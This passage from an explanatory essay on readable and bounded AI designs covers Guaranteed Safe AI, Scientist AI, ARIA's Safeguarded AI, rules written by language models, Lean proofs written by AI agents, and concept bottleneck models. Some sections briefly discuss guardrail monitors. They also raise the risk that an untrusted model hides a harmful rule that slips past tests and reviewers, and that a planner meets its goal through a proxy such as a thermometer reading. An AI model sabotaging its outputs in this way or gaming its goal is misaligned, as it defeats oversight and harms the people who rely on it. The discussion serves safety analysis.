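If M is the world model, φ the specification, π the system's way of choosing actions, and ε the largest risk that people will tolerate, the verifier has to prove that

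P(φ holds | M, π) ≥ 1 − ε.

An invented example is a system that plans deliveries of refrigerated vaccine. Its specification limits the chance of a batch spoiling on any journey to 1 in 100,000. According to the world model, a lorry's main cooler fails on 1 journey in 1,000, its backup fails on 1 journey in 100, the failures are independent, and a batch spoils only if both fail. The risk is then 1/1,000 × 1/100, which is exactly 1 in 100,000. The verifier can therefore prove that a plan meets the specification if the plan uses only lorries with working backups.

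Now suppose that both coolers run off the same battery and most failures of the main cooler happen because the battery is flat. The true risk is then close to 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the limit. The plan is unsafe even though the proof contains no mistake. Further checking by the verifier would not reveal the problem, because it can only derive what follows from the world model.

This is why somebody has to take responsibility for the world model. AI could draft it or learn parts of it from data, but the proof can't establish that the model matches the world. The model also goes out of date. If the distributor buys lorries with a different cooling system, the failure rates change, and somebody has to notice and revise the figures. The model must also describe everything a delivery changes and everything that can stop one from working, which brings back the frame and qualification problems.

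Someone has to write the specification too, because measurement can't determine how much risk is acceptable. The specification may also omit something everyone takes for granted. A planner could meet the spoilage limit by sending no vaccine, so the specification needs another clause about supply. A new vaccine that must stay at −70 °C would require another revision.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a programme to develop the idea. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes one team the agency funded, which worked on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of mathematical models from what it learned. It was doing knowledge engineering much as Feigenbaum's colleagues did, but instead of if-then rules it produced models that a verifier can use.

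### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors proposed limiting an AI's goals rather than its knowledge. Their "Scientist AI" has two main parts, both learned. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to estimate the probability that a given statement is true. The system would answer questions but would have no goals and take no actions.

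One use of the Scientist AI would be as a guardrail on another AI. Before the other AI acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action will cause serious harm, and simple code would block the action if the estimate is above a threshold. People can read both the threshold and the estimate. Bengio and his colleagues also want the Scientist AI's theories to be understandable to people, but the knowledge behind those theories comes from data.

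### How the designs differ

The table compares who or what supplies the knowledge, what is learned, what people read, and what is supposed to keep the system within limits.

| Proposal | Source of the knowledge | Learned parts | What a person reads | What limits capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Emulation | People who make their reasoning explicit, plus training data | A few models trained for specific tasks | The workflow and a record of each run | Human-like methods, and settings the user controls |
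| Comprehensive AI services | Developers and training data for each service | Potentially every service | Task descriptions, outputs and test results | Each service's task, budget and access |
| Open agency model | Mostly training data, with people choosing the aims | Planners, critics and the systems that carry out plans | Rival plans and criticisms of them | Separate roles and human approval |
| Ought's process supervision | People who divide up the task, plus training data | The model that does each step | The input and output of each step | The steps people have defined |
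| Guaranteed Safe AI | Specialists, with help from AI | The system under test, and possibly parts of the world model | The world model and the specification | Only behaviour with a valid proof is allowed |
| Scientist AI | Training data | Both main parts | Explanations and probabilities | The system has no goals and takes no actions |

Only Cognitive Emulation, process supervision and Guaranteed Safe AI require people to write down much about how to do a task or how the world works. The other designs leave most of that to learning and put the readable material at the boundaries between parts.

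### What happened to them

Conjecture did not finish Cognitive Emulation. In March 2026 its chief executive, Connor Leahy, announced that the company's project was drawing to a close. He became US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. It is hard to learn much about the design from this outcome because Conjecture had withheld most technical details in 2023 to avoid helping companies that were racing to build powerful AI. One reader complained at the time that what Conjecture had published was more of a wish than a research agenda.

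Safeguarded AI still exists but has changed direction. ARIA had planned to pay a non-profit organisation to develop machine-learning systems that could use its mathematical tools. ARIA's *Funded projects* puts the award at £18 million, about 30 percent of the programme's £59 million budget. The work was due to run from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027, according to ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 Programme Solicitation Call* (2025). ARIA cancelled the award shortly before applications were due on 1 October 2025.

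Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities the dedicated team was meant to develop. He also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have turned down every applicant.

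ARIA later dropped a planned round of funding for industrial applications such as energy and supply chains, though existing projects could finish. It had hoped to show that companies could offer dangerous AI capabilities through a restricted interface with safety guarantees instead of an open chat service, but by then companies had already made such capabilities openly available. Under a new director, Nora Ammann, ARIA revised its plan in May 2026 to concentrate on cybersecurity and tools for mathematical proof. It then invited proposals for the most ambitious security-critical systems that teams could verify with current AI.

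This change also makes the world model much easier to write, although that isn't the reason ARIA gave. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. A firewall is a program that decides which messages may pass between networks. Its world model consists largely of the rules of a programming language and a communication protocol, which people have already defined exactly. A supply chain is harder to model because it includes drivers, weather and customs officers. An attacker may still get around the firewall by a route that its model doesn't include, such as bribing an employee.

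Ought's main product, a research assistant called Elicit, became a separate company in 2023. Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. Drexler's two works described how people could organise AI, so there was no project to cancel. The Oxford institute that published the first of them closed in 2024.

### The objection from history

A reader of Conjecture's 2023 proposal for Cognitive Emulation objected that it seemed similar to earlier attempts at AI, which hadn't worked at all until researchers switched to deep learning. The reader concluded that an emulation would be harder to build than any other kind of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, so somebody else would build AGI first.

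"Hadn't worked at all" is too strong, given what XCON did for DEC. But the objection is reasonable if it means that people could not extend hand-written knowledge to open-ended subjects at an acceptable cost. Conjecture partly accepted this. In a footnote to the proposal, it wrote that AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, is more powerful than Deep Blue and in some sense simpler, even though Deep Blue took a lot of custom human work.

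The proposal already addressed the objection by allowing learned parts, as long as they were few and developers kept track of them. A neural network could therefore do the perceptual work that most expert systems left to their users.

However, the number of learned parts doesn't show how much they affect the outcome. Imagine a ten-step workflow for deciding insurance claims. Nine steps are ordinary code that does things like fetch the policy, check the dates and add up the receipts. The remaining step uses a language model to judge whether the claimant's story is believable. Everyone knows where this one learned part is, but it decides most disputed cases. An auditor who reads the other nine steps will learn very little about why the company rejected a claim.

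The developers could make that step smaller by writing down what makes a story believable. They would then need to interview claims handlers, turn the answers into instructions and revise them as fraudsters adapted, which is the work that made expert systems expensive. So a designer can avoid most of the encoding work by giving the difficult judgements to a learned part, or avoid most of the opacity by writing the judgements out, but it is hard to do both. Measuring how often the final decision changes when a learned part gives a different answer would be more useful than counting the learned parts.

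Cognitive Emulation also relies on people being able to explain how they think. Another reader of the proposal, an average club chess player, described looking a few moves ahead but finding good moves mostly through an intuition, built up from many games and puzzles, that the player could not explain. If that is how people play chess, a program that is good at chess for human reasons would combine an opaque intuition with a shallow search. The player thought AlphaZero already worked in much this way.

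Leahy and Alfour knew that much human skill is unwritten. They noted that mathematicians pass on many of their techniques for finding proofs by word of mouth, and they called distilling such intuitions into reusable software a major milestone. They saw books as too rigid for this and wanted an interactive form of teaching. Their approach still faces the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, because the mathematicians would have at least as much trouble describing their skill as MYCIN's physicians did.

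The objection is much weaker against Drexler's proposals and Scientist AI, because nearly all of their knowledge comes from training. Its strength against Guaranteed Safe AI depends on what the world model covers. A model of a communication protocol is about as stable and well defined as a tax code, and tax software has used hand-written rules for decades. A model of everything an AI assistant might affect would be closer to Cyc.

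### Many parts and one behaviour

Even if designers have the resources to build such a system, dividing it into parts may not make it understandable. A reader who compared Cognitive Emulation with the open agency model pointed out that both seemed to assume it would. Nothing guarantees that an arbitrary collection of components will be easier to interpret, correct or redirect than a single network, so this has to be shown for each architecture.

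The same reader noted that a system isn't interpretable just because it outputs plans. The city officials in the flooding example can read the model's recommendation of a barrier 4 metres high, and perhaps a clear argument for it. But the computation that produced that height and selected which risks to mention took place inside a network. The officials can usefully check the argument against the evidence, but this only tests the plan and doesn't show them what else the planner would do.

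A program made of readable parts can also become unreadable as the parts accumulate. Leahy and Alfour say that adding many simple features to a program nearly always makes it complex. Their example is Voyager, a system in which GPT-4 stored Minecraft skills as small programs. Early skills had sensible names such as "mineCoalOre". Later ones included "mineFiveCoalOresV2" and "catchFiveFishSafely", which suggests that the system was writing a new routine for each situation instead of improving an old one. The 150 redundant rules that McDermott's group removed from R1 in 1980 had built up in a similar way.

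Leahy and Alfour propose applying established software engineering, with stricter checks before a program runs, monitoring while it runs, and good records afterwards. They also give a warning from conventional software, a former Oracle employee's description of the company's database as millions of lines of code that depend on thousands of interacting settings. Although every line was readable, changing one meant running millions of tests over several days.

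Limits on each part don't necessarily limit the whole, either. Three readers who examined the 2023 proposal together asked how understanding a system's present abilities would let anyone predict its future ones. Neuroscientists who fully understood a two-year-old's brain would know what the child could do now, but not what the same person could do at thirty. The problem is greatest for a system that keeps learning after its developers have approved it.

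The speed and number of emulations also matter. One emulation working at human speed is about as useful as one more employee. A thousand copies, each running a thousand times faster than a person, would do a million person-years of work every year. A critic argued that this would amount to a different AI system, with dangers that studying one copy might not reveal. Leahy accepted in a 2023 interview that somebody could probably make an emulation superhuman just by changing some variables, and that it would then no longer be safe. Similarly, a footnote in the proposal says the design would "allow the user to limit" the system, which means the operator would have to keep any limit in place.

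A reader with a background in neuroscience thought that an artificial system built from brain-like modules would be far easier to control than a brain, because engineers could read every connection, change it, restore an earlier state and repeat the same test thousands of times. This is a fair point, but engineers can do all of this with an ordinary neural network too. The benefit of modules comes from knowing what each one does, which developers have to establish separately.

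### Slower designs and faster rivals

A company that spends years making its system readable may find that nobody wants it because a rival has already released a better, unreadable one. Conjecture acknowledged that its approach was a slower path to AGI, and several readers thought this slowness was fatal to the project. One would have liked the project much more if it had started seven years earlier. Another, who had studied both neuroscience and machine learning, estimated that the project would take 10 to 15 years, while mainstream AI would become catastrophically dangerous within about five. This reader thought that finishing in two or three years would take hundreds or thousands of people and at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and guessed that Conjecture had a few million.

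These were personal guesses, and the last ones came with the caveat that they might be too pessimistic. Somebody replied that a rival human genome project started about seven years after the first and finished at about the same time. But that rival used a faster method, while Conjecture was proposing to start late with a slower one.

One way to avoid losing the race is to get everybody to slow down. A participant in a later discussion argued that if opaque systems will probably kill everyone and readable ones probably won't, people should say so and agree to use the readable ones, even though they work less well. Societies sometimes make such agreements, as when they require aircraft makers to meet safety standards that delay new models. But a bounded design would then depend on laws and treaties that its engineers can't supply, and a single company that ignored them could undo the benefit.

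The other way is to build something that improves when the rivals do. ARIA moved in this direction. Dalrymple concluded that a dedicated machine-learning team, which would have competed with the largest AI companies at training models, was no longer worth the money. The proof tools benefit from those companies' progress, because a better model finds more proofs. A small, trusted program checks each proof, so nobody needs to understand the model that found it. Dalrymple also expected AI companies to train on such tasks, because a proof has to cover every case, so it is much harder to fake than a program that only has to pass some tests.

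The argument about competition is therefore strongest against designs meant to replace the leading models at general tasks. It is weaker against a readable component that checks or limits their work, as long as the check doesn't slow them down too much. ARIA argues that AI agents now write software much faster than human engineers can, but the means of verifying it haven't kept up. A company that can verify its software automatically might release it sooner than one that relies on human reviewers.

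Proofs help when somebody can state precisely what "correct" means, as for a firewall. No one has such a specification for giving medical advice or running a business, which are tasks companies are eager to use AI for.

### Whether opacity was inevitable

Some people think there was never a real choice between readable and unreadable AI. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has often complained that neural networks are giant inscrutable matrices, huge tables of numbers that no one can interpret. In 2025 a group of researchers and programmers debated what he thought the alternative would have been.

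One participant, whose first colleagues as a programmer were veterans of the 1980s boom in expert systems, argued that intelligence in general resists readable rules, just as perception does. On this view, anything that turns numbers into probabilities by weighing them will look like a giant matrix, whatever its inventor intended. The argument is less persuasive outside perception, because much useful reasoning, such as checking a contract against a regulation, starts from words and ends in a definite answer.

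Another participant appealed to Shane Legg's 2006 proof that, roughly, any program able to learn to predict every sequence up to a certain complexity must itself be about that complex, so no short program can predict everything. If the world is complicated, a system that predicts it well must contain a great deal of information.

The theorem rules out a complete theory of intelligence that fits on a page. But it is about the length of the program, and a long text can still be readable. A telephone directory is long, but anyone can look up a number in it. The theorem also concerns predictors that can handle every sequence, including ones nobody will ever meet. It therefore doesn't show that a system's knowledge has to be in a form people can't read.

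Most of those who thought opacity was avoidable imagined a readable learning method that would store what it learned in a known format, rather than people typing in facts such as "tyres are usually black". A person might never read all of a billion concepts, but could look up any one of them and see how the system used it. Another participant objected that the procedure for training GPT-3 was also fairly simple and readable. People still couldn't read the result. Some other method might learn as well and produce results in a readable format, but no one in the debate could point to one.

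An argument from computer security supports trying bounded designs. Engineers make a complex system secure by restricting how they build it, rather than building it without restrictions and then trying to prove it safe. Such a proof may be out of reach even for a very small program. For example, a program can start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd, until it reaches 1. Starting from 6, it produces 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The Collatz conjecture is the claim that this program reaches 1 from every starting number, and it has gone unproven for decades.

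The example shows why it is risky to leave a proof until the end, but it also suggests that readability is not enough. A child can read the Collatz rule, yet mathematicians struggled to work out its long-run behaviour. A designer who wants predictable behaviour has to exclude such rules, however clear they are, and accept a restricted language like those Levesque and Brachman recommended.

### An opaque model with readable goals

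A possible compromise is to let the system's knowledge be opaque and require only that its goals be readable. This division is natural in theory. AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent, has one part that predicts outcomes and another that scores them. A participant in the 2025 debate thought most people would accept an opaque predictor if they could be confident about the scoring. A system much more intelligent than people would have to know things they couldn't understand, but its goals could be quite simple.

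The participant hoped that researchers could find a similar structure inside trained networks and replace the learned goals with readable ones. This assumes that a network's preferences can be separated from its predictions, but training doesn't require the network to store them separately.

Even if the goal and the world model are separate, there is a further difficulty, because the goal has to refer to something in the model. Suppose the vaccine planner has a learned world model and the readable goal "no spoiled batch reaches a patient". The model has to contain a quantity that stands for "spoiled". The developers find one that is high for every spoiled batch among 10,000 past deliveries and low for all the others, and they connect the goal to it.

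But the thermometers always worked in those 10,000 deliveries, so the records fit equally well whether the quantity represents spoilage or a high thermometer reading. If it represents the reading, the planner can meet its goal by choosing lorries whose thermometers read low, and the goal would look just as reasonable to an auditor as before.

One participant suggested a way round this for systems that describe the world at several levels. If people could read the system's description of chemistry, they could work up from rubber molecules to find its concept of a tyre. For the vaccine, they could start from the proteins that heat destroys. This requires at least one level that people can read, so the world model would no longer be completely opaque.

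Guaranteed Safe AI has the same requirement, because a specification can only use quantities that its world model contains. An opaque world model may therefore be acceptable for estimating how likely a cooler is to fail, but not for representing the terms people use to state the limits, such as "spoiled", "patient" and "reaches". Somebody has to be able to check what those terms refer to, in conditions where the usual signs are misleading, and repeat the check whenever the model is retrained.

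## Tests of having language models write the rules

An opaque model could write a world model that people can read. AI safety researchers debated a general version of this idea soon after GPT-4's release. A hospital that wants automated medical advice can't test a language model on every possible question, and it can't read the model's weights. It could instead have the language model write an expert system that gives the advice. The hospital would then have to trust only the rules, much as a mathematician can accept a proof without trusting whoever found it. It could check, for example, that no combination of answers leads the program to recommend homeopathy.

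The researcher who proposed having language models write the rules thought that labour, more than poor performance, had held back the older transparent programs. IBM's question-answering system Watson took a large team four years to build. A large number of language models might do 1,000 years' worth of programming in a weekend, and the labour of encoding rules would then hardly matter.

### Skills with no readable program

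Critics of the proposal doubted that such programs were possible. One pointed out that every known example of general intelligence is a brain or a large trained network, not an expert system. Intelligence may consist of too many small heuristics for anyone to follow, regardless of who wrote them down. Another critic expected rules to fail on tasks with many special cases, such as judging whether a review is favourable. Readable rules would help people understand each failure, but a small trained network would probably fail less often.

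A strong chess program has to value some odd features of a position because players who have them tend to win, so the only explanation is that this works on average. The proposer didn't mind this, because people often give each other such advice (to solve a maze, try starting from the end), and it is easy to understand without a deeper reason. That is a good defence of one heuristic, but when a program adds thousands together, a reader could understand each one and still not know which of them decided a move.

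Several participants therefore fell back on mixed programs, which combine readable code with a neural network. A network that scores positions for an explicit search is easier to understand than one that outputs a move directly. A language model could also write 1,000 small functions, each detecting a feature such as a king with three pawns in front of it. The functions would pass their results to a network, which could then be smaller, though experiments would have to show how much smaller. Stockfish was nearly 300 Elo points weaker with its hand-written formula than with a network, but a mixed program would lose less because it would still have a network to combine the features.

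Writing a readable program for a task can't be harder than completely explaining how a trained network does it, because researchers could turn a complete explanation into a program. It may be easier, since the program can use a different method. This argument doesn't show that either is possible, and a partial explanation of a network can be useful even if nobody could run it as a program.

### Twenty-two patterns for court decisions

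In *RuleChef*, Kovács, Verdha and Recski (2026) had a language model write rules to find personal information in European Court of Human Rights decisions, the first step in anonymizing the decisions. The rules were text patterns, one of which matched "no." followed by four to six digits, a slash and two to four more digits, the format of the court's case numbers.

The model received 1,000 short excerpts in which people had marked the personal information. It wrote rules from most of them, and software tested the rules on the rest. The model then received a sample of the failures and proposed changes, which the software kept only if they worked on the excerpts it had set aside. The process took about 12 minutes and produced 22 rules. The table compares these rules with two neural networks on 127 complete decisions.

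| System | Precision | Marked items found | Direct identifiers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 model-written rules | 74% | 72% | 83% |
| Longformer, trained on 1,013 decisions | 84% | 92% | not reported |
| RoBERTa, used without special training | 44% | 91% | not reported |

Precision here is roughly the share of flagged text that really was personal information. Direct identifiers are details that identify someone on their own, such as a full name.

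Encoding the rules took almost no effort, and a person could read all 22 in an afternoon. But a court that relied on them would leave about one in six direct identifiers in the published text. Longformer did clearly better, though it had learned from whole decisions, while the rules came from excerpts of at most 600 characters.

Rules the model wrote in a single pass scored 74 out of 100 on items with a regular format, such as dates and case numbers, but only 7 on items defined by meaning, such as people and places. Revising the rules with the held-out test raised these scores to about 84 and 44. Revising them without that test lowered the score on regular-format items to 63, because the model wrote patterns that fitted the failures it had just seen.

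The rules' failures were easy to diagnose. For example, the case-number rule missed "nos. 6210/73 and 6877/75" because it didn't allow for the plural, and anyone who can read the pattern can see how to fix it. There is no comparable way to fix Longformer when it misses a name.

In *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), a language model wrote Python rules for screening venture capital investments. Its second round of rules was more specialised, which made it more precise but meant it found fewer of the successes. The rules could use only information already sorted into fields, and detecting patterns in the wording of a job description may require a language model.

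### How many of the rules are right

A rule base can score well while some of its rules are wrong, so a few projects had people check individual statements. In *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2025) had language models write knowledge bases in Prolog, a logic programming language long used for expert systems. Their program prompts a model for concepts related to a starting topic, such as the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft, then prompts it about each of those in turn. Of 250 statements they checked, 99.2 percent were correct.

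Most of these statements were simple facts, such as who wrote what, and a statement that two concepts are "related" is hard to get wrong. Rules for telling similar cases apart did worse. In *From Confusion to Clarity* (2026), a model used data from the online shop Flipkart to write rules for separating pairs of categories that a classifier tended to confuse. Three of the project's authors judged 50 of the rules alongside example queries and accepted 87.3 percent on average. They recommended that experts approve every rule before such a system is used where mistakes are serious.

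A rule base as large as XCON's, with 6,200 rules, would contain about 50 wrong statements at the first error rate and about 790 at the second. Neither rate comes from a domain like computer configuration, so these figures show only how much the number of errors depends on the kind of statement.

Experts may also disagree about which rules are right. *What Should an LLM Know?* (2026) tested whether reviewed rules help a model choose software settings. The method with expert review ranked best on seven of eight tasks, which is good evidence that review helps. On one task, two experts separately reviewed the same initial claims. Both accepted six unchanged. One corrected and kept another two, while the other marked two as uncertain and left them out. The method ranked best on seven tasks with either expert's rules, so the ranking does not show which expert was right.

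Garrido-Merchán and Puente's program also prompts the model to explain each relation and stores the explanation as a comment. Prolog ignores comments, so although this seems an easy way to supply missing justifications, a false one could go unnoticed. The same would be true of a comment next to MYCIN's tetracycline rule.

Rules also still interact in hidden ways, although data can help to manage this. When two of RuleChef's patterns match the same piece of text, the program uses the one with the higher priority or, if they tie, the one that was more accurate in testing. *RLIE* (2025) has a language model propose rules in ordinary English and decide whether each applies to a case. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then fits weights for all the rules together. Two rules that repeat the same evidence therefore share its weight, whereas MYCIN would have counted that evidence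 twice.

However, the weights are right only for that set of rules. A reader also can't see how the language model decides that a rule applies. The rule "The applicant has relevant experience" is easy to read, but most of the judgement is in deciding what counts as relevant.

### Proofs that nobody has to read

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that models can take over encoding. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in which a computer checks every step. These proofs can have no gaps, so somebody has to spell out everything that mathematicians normally leave to the reader. According to a Chinese newspaper report, *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026), 15 people spent six years on a computer-checked proof of just one early theorem in the classification of finite simple groups.

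The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to write a complete Lean version of the proof in 24 days. The Lean version has about 43.1 million lines. It draws on 715 papers and books, according to *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues.

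In August 2026, dozens of agents running a model from the AI company Anthropic took 11 days to write a checked, 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that 1,000 agents later proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours, with a proof one-seventh as long. The second attempt was easier in one respect because the agents started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the first proof.

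Each statement cost very little by the standards of knowledge engineering. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* estimates that the first successful run would have cost $300,000 at the public price of a comparable model. That is about $10 for each of the 29,500 theorems in the proof, compared with very roughly $1,500 for each axiom or rule in Project Halo. The units differ and the estimate leaves out staff and failed attempts, but these differences are unlikely to explain a 150-fold gap.

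Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that showed which statements depended on others and which still needed a proof.

People hardly had to read any of the result. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* says that the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. A separate program confirmed that this line matched the version in Mathlib, Lean's main public library, and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, compiled the code himself and reported in a blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), that it passed Lean's checks. The Next Web reports that he also had an agent list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof,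 and that he inspected the 100 or so it found in case one exploited a flaw in Lean.

This worked because Lean's checker is reliable and the claim is short. If the statement is right and the checker accepts the proof, the theorem is true, however strange the 13 million lines look. A longer claim takes more reading to check. The statement of the classification theorem has to define several infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones, and a mistake in one definition could leave a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Even so, nobody has to read the 43.1 million lines of proof, which would take about 120,000 hours at ten seconds a line.

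The checker also limits the harm a false step can do. The agents in the Fermat project wrote the intermediate statements themselves and caught several false ones early by reviewing one another's work. If they had missed one, they would have wasted time trying to prove it, but the checker would have kept it out of the finished proof. A medical rule base has no such checker, so a false rule about which bacteria need oxygen would fire and change the prescription.

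In medicine, no one can write a line of logic that defines good advice for every patient, and no program can check a rule against the human body. Law is somewhat easier because a person can check a rule against an authoritative text, but a program can't prove that the rule correctly captures the meaning of "living together as a couple". The source may also be wrong. Lean's strict checking exposed 34 noteworthy problems that Axiom had to resolve in the published proof of the classification, but no such check would reveal a textbook's mistakes if a model turned them into medical rules.

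Readability hardly mattered in the best example of models writing formal knowledge. The checked version of Fermat's theorem doesn't provide a guide that lets people explore a modern proof, and Buzzard still plans to produce one. People do have to read the code submitted to Mathlib, which doesn't currently accept reviews by AI, and a queue has formed there. The Next Web counts about 3,000 open proposals for changes, more than 600 of them actively waiting for review.

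### Ten minutes a rule

For a rule base outside mathematics, reviewing a rule is separate work from writing it. Suppose that a language model had written XCON's 6,200 rules with no human labor, and an engineer needed ten minutes to judge each one. The first review would take about 1,030 hours, or seven months of full-time work. Since about half the rules changed every year, each later year would add about 520 hours. DEC's 59 maintenance staff could easily have done these reviews.

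The ten-minute figure is only an assumption. Pathologists needed about two minutes to write a ripple-down rule, but they had just seen the case that prompted it. Someone reviewing a model's rule needs similar context, such as the cases the rule was meant to fix and the cases it would change.

Reading the rules one at a time would also miss how they interact. There are more than 18,000 possible steps from one rule to the next, and spending ten minutes on each would take over 3,000 hours. The engineer would probably check far fewer and rely on tests.

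The amount of human review also depends on how the model makes changes. Kovács and colleagues found that repeated runs gave different results, so a model regenerating the whole rule base each year might change thousands of rules that were still correct. This does no harm in mathematics, where Lean can check a new proof as easily as the old one, but a human reviewer of the rules would have to start again. It is therefore better to have the model propose small changes to the existing rules, even if a fresh version would be tidier.

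### What tests can take over

Software can do much of the checking that needs no knowledge of the subject. It can find duplicate rules, rules that can never fire, and pairs of rules that reach opposite conclusions about the same case. It can rerun thousands of old cases after every change and show the reviewer only those whose answers changed. If the rule language is restricted enough, software can also prove that a stated limit holds for every possible input, for example that no patient under 8 gets tetracycline.

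Tests on past cases are much weaker evidence about rules that rarely apply. One of RuleChef's rules for quantities matched twice in the held-out excerpts and was right both times. But it also matched case numbers such as 1432/03, which look like fractions, and did very badly on new text. Kovács and colleagues guard against this by ranking rules on a cautious estimate of their accuracy, the lower end of a confidence interval. At the usual 95 percent level, that estimate is about 34 percent for a rule that was right 2 times out of 2, and 89 percent for one that was right 95 times out of 100.

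A similar calculation gives the number of test cases a safety-critical rule would need. If a rule fires n times in testing without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the same level of confidence. Showing that it errs less than once in 1,000 firings therefore takes about 3,000 firings without a mistake. If the rule applies to one patient in 10,000, the hospital needs records of about 30 million patients. A model can easily write rules for rare cases, but these rules are the hardest to test, so an expert has to judge them by their reasons.

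The expert must also decide whether the tests are right. If physicians often prescribed too many drugs, as the ones in MYCIN's evaluation did, a rule that copies them will score well. Tests can show that a program obeys the age limit for tetracycline, but not that the limit is right. Even if a rule that rejects loan applicants from certain streets predicts defaults correctly, a person has to notice that it is unfair or illegal.

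The proposal was meant to let people use code from a model they did not trust, but such a model might hide a harmful rule among thousands of good ones. If the rule fired only for a rare combination of facts, ordinary tests would almost certainly miss it, and a reviewer with ten minutes might take it for another specialised exception. The proposer thought a model that only writes software would be easier to make trustworthy than one that pursues its own goals in the world. Designers can also make it harder to hide a rule by using a language in which software can list every condition that leads to a dangerous action, so that the reviewer can work backwards from the action.

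## Tests of whether a readable intermediate step carries the real reasoning

An expert who reviews a hand-written rule knows that the program will apply it as written, but has no such assurance with a neural network. Some designs try to provide it by making the network produce a readable intermediate step, such as a list of named features, the answers to smaller questions, or a written chain of reasoning. An auditor can then read that step instead of the weights, but this helps only if the answer depends on it. Researchers can test that by changing the step and seeing whether the answer changes as it should.

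### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model has two learned parts. The first takes an input x, such as an X-ray, and predicts a set of named concepts c, such as "bone spur" and "narrow joint space". The second predicts the answer y from those concepts alone, so the structure is

x → c → y.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) tested this design on two tasks, and the readable step reduced accuracy little or not at all. The first task was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 on 36,369 knee X-rays, for which radiologists had scored ten concepts. The bottleneck models had a typical error of 0.42 to 0.44, compared with 0.44 for a standard network. The second was to identify 200 bird species from photographs, using 112 concepts such as wing colour. The best bottleneck model misidentified 19.9 percent of the birds, compared with 17.5 percent for the standard network.

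The two-part design also let people correct the model. If the first part mistakes a flaw in the image for a bone spur, a radiologist can change that concept and the second part will recalculate the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by substituting radiologists' scores for the model's, and correcting two concepts reduced the error on X-rays from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

However, in one version they trained both parts together and gave concept accuracy very little weight. Substituting the correct concept scores then made the grades slightly less accurate. The second part had learned to use the scores in a way that did not match their names.

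### What a score of 0.63 can mean

Most of these models represent a concept as a score between 0 and 1, and small differences between scores can carry information unrelated to the concept. Researchers call this leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why it matters with a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. One of the model's concepts is the tumour's grade, meaning how aggressive it looks under the microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but the model has no concept for that.

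Suppose the biopsy image contains faint clues about whether the cancer has spread. In training, the first part learns to give high-grade tumours a score of 0.61 when the clues are absent and 0.63 when they are present. The second part learns to recommend surgery below 0.62 and drugs that treat the whole body above it. A physician would read both scores as "probably high grade" and could not see why two patients with these scores got different treatments.

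Correcting the score could make the recommendation worse. If a pathologist confirms that the first patient's tumour is high grade and changes the score from 0.61 to 1, the recommendation switches to drugs, although nothing suggests that this patient's cancer has spread.

Training the two parts separately does not prevent leakage, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network to score images of handwritten digits on two concepts, "is it a 4?" and "is it a 5?", using images that included no 4s or 5s. The true answer to both questions was always no, so the concepts could not help anyone tell odd digits from even ones. A second network that received only the scores still classified 69 percent of the digits correctly as odd or even, when guessing would have given 50 percent. The scores reflected how much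 each image looked like a 4 or a 5, which was enough to distinguish many of the other digits.

Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer depended on three independent facts, but the model had concepts for only two. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a network that received the true values of those two concepts scored 0.875. The bottleneck model scored 0.999, so the values it produced for the two concepts must have included information about the third fact. Training had filled the coverage gap left by the missing concept without leaving any sign for a reader.

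### Nonsense concepts

One way to test whether a model's accuracy depends on the meaning of its concepts is to replace them with nonsense and see whether the accuracy collapses. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) describes how researchers replaced every concept name in a bird classifier with a random phrase such as "bird pizza", then had software label the images with these phrases. The classifier could still identify birds correctly from one or two of the phrases, because the labelling method had tied each phrase to particular species and "bird pizza" worked as another name for a species.

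*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a similar result for bottlenecks that developers add to a network after training it. Random combinations of the network's internal values did almost as well as the same number of learned concepts. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the concepts mean what their names suggest.

### Remedies and their costs

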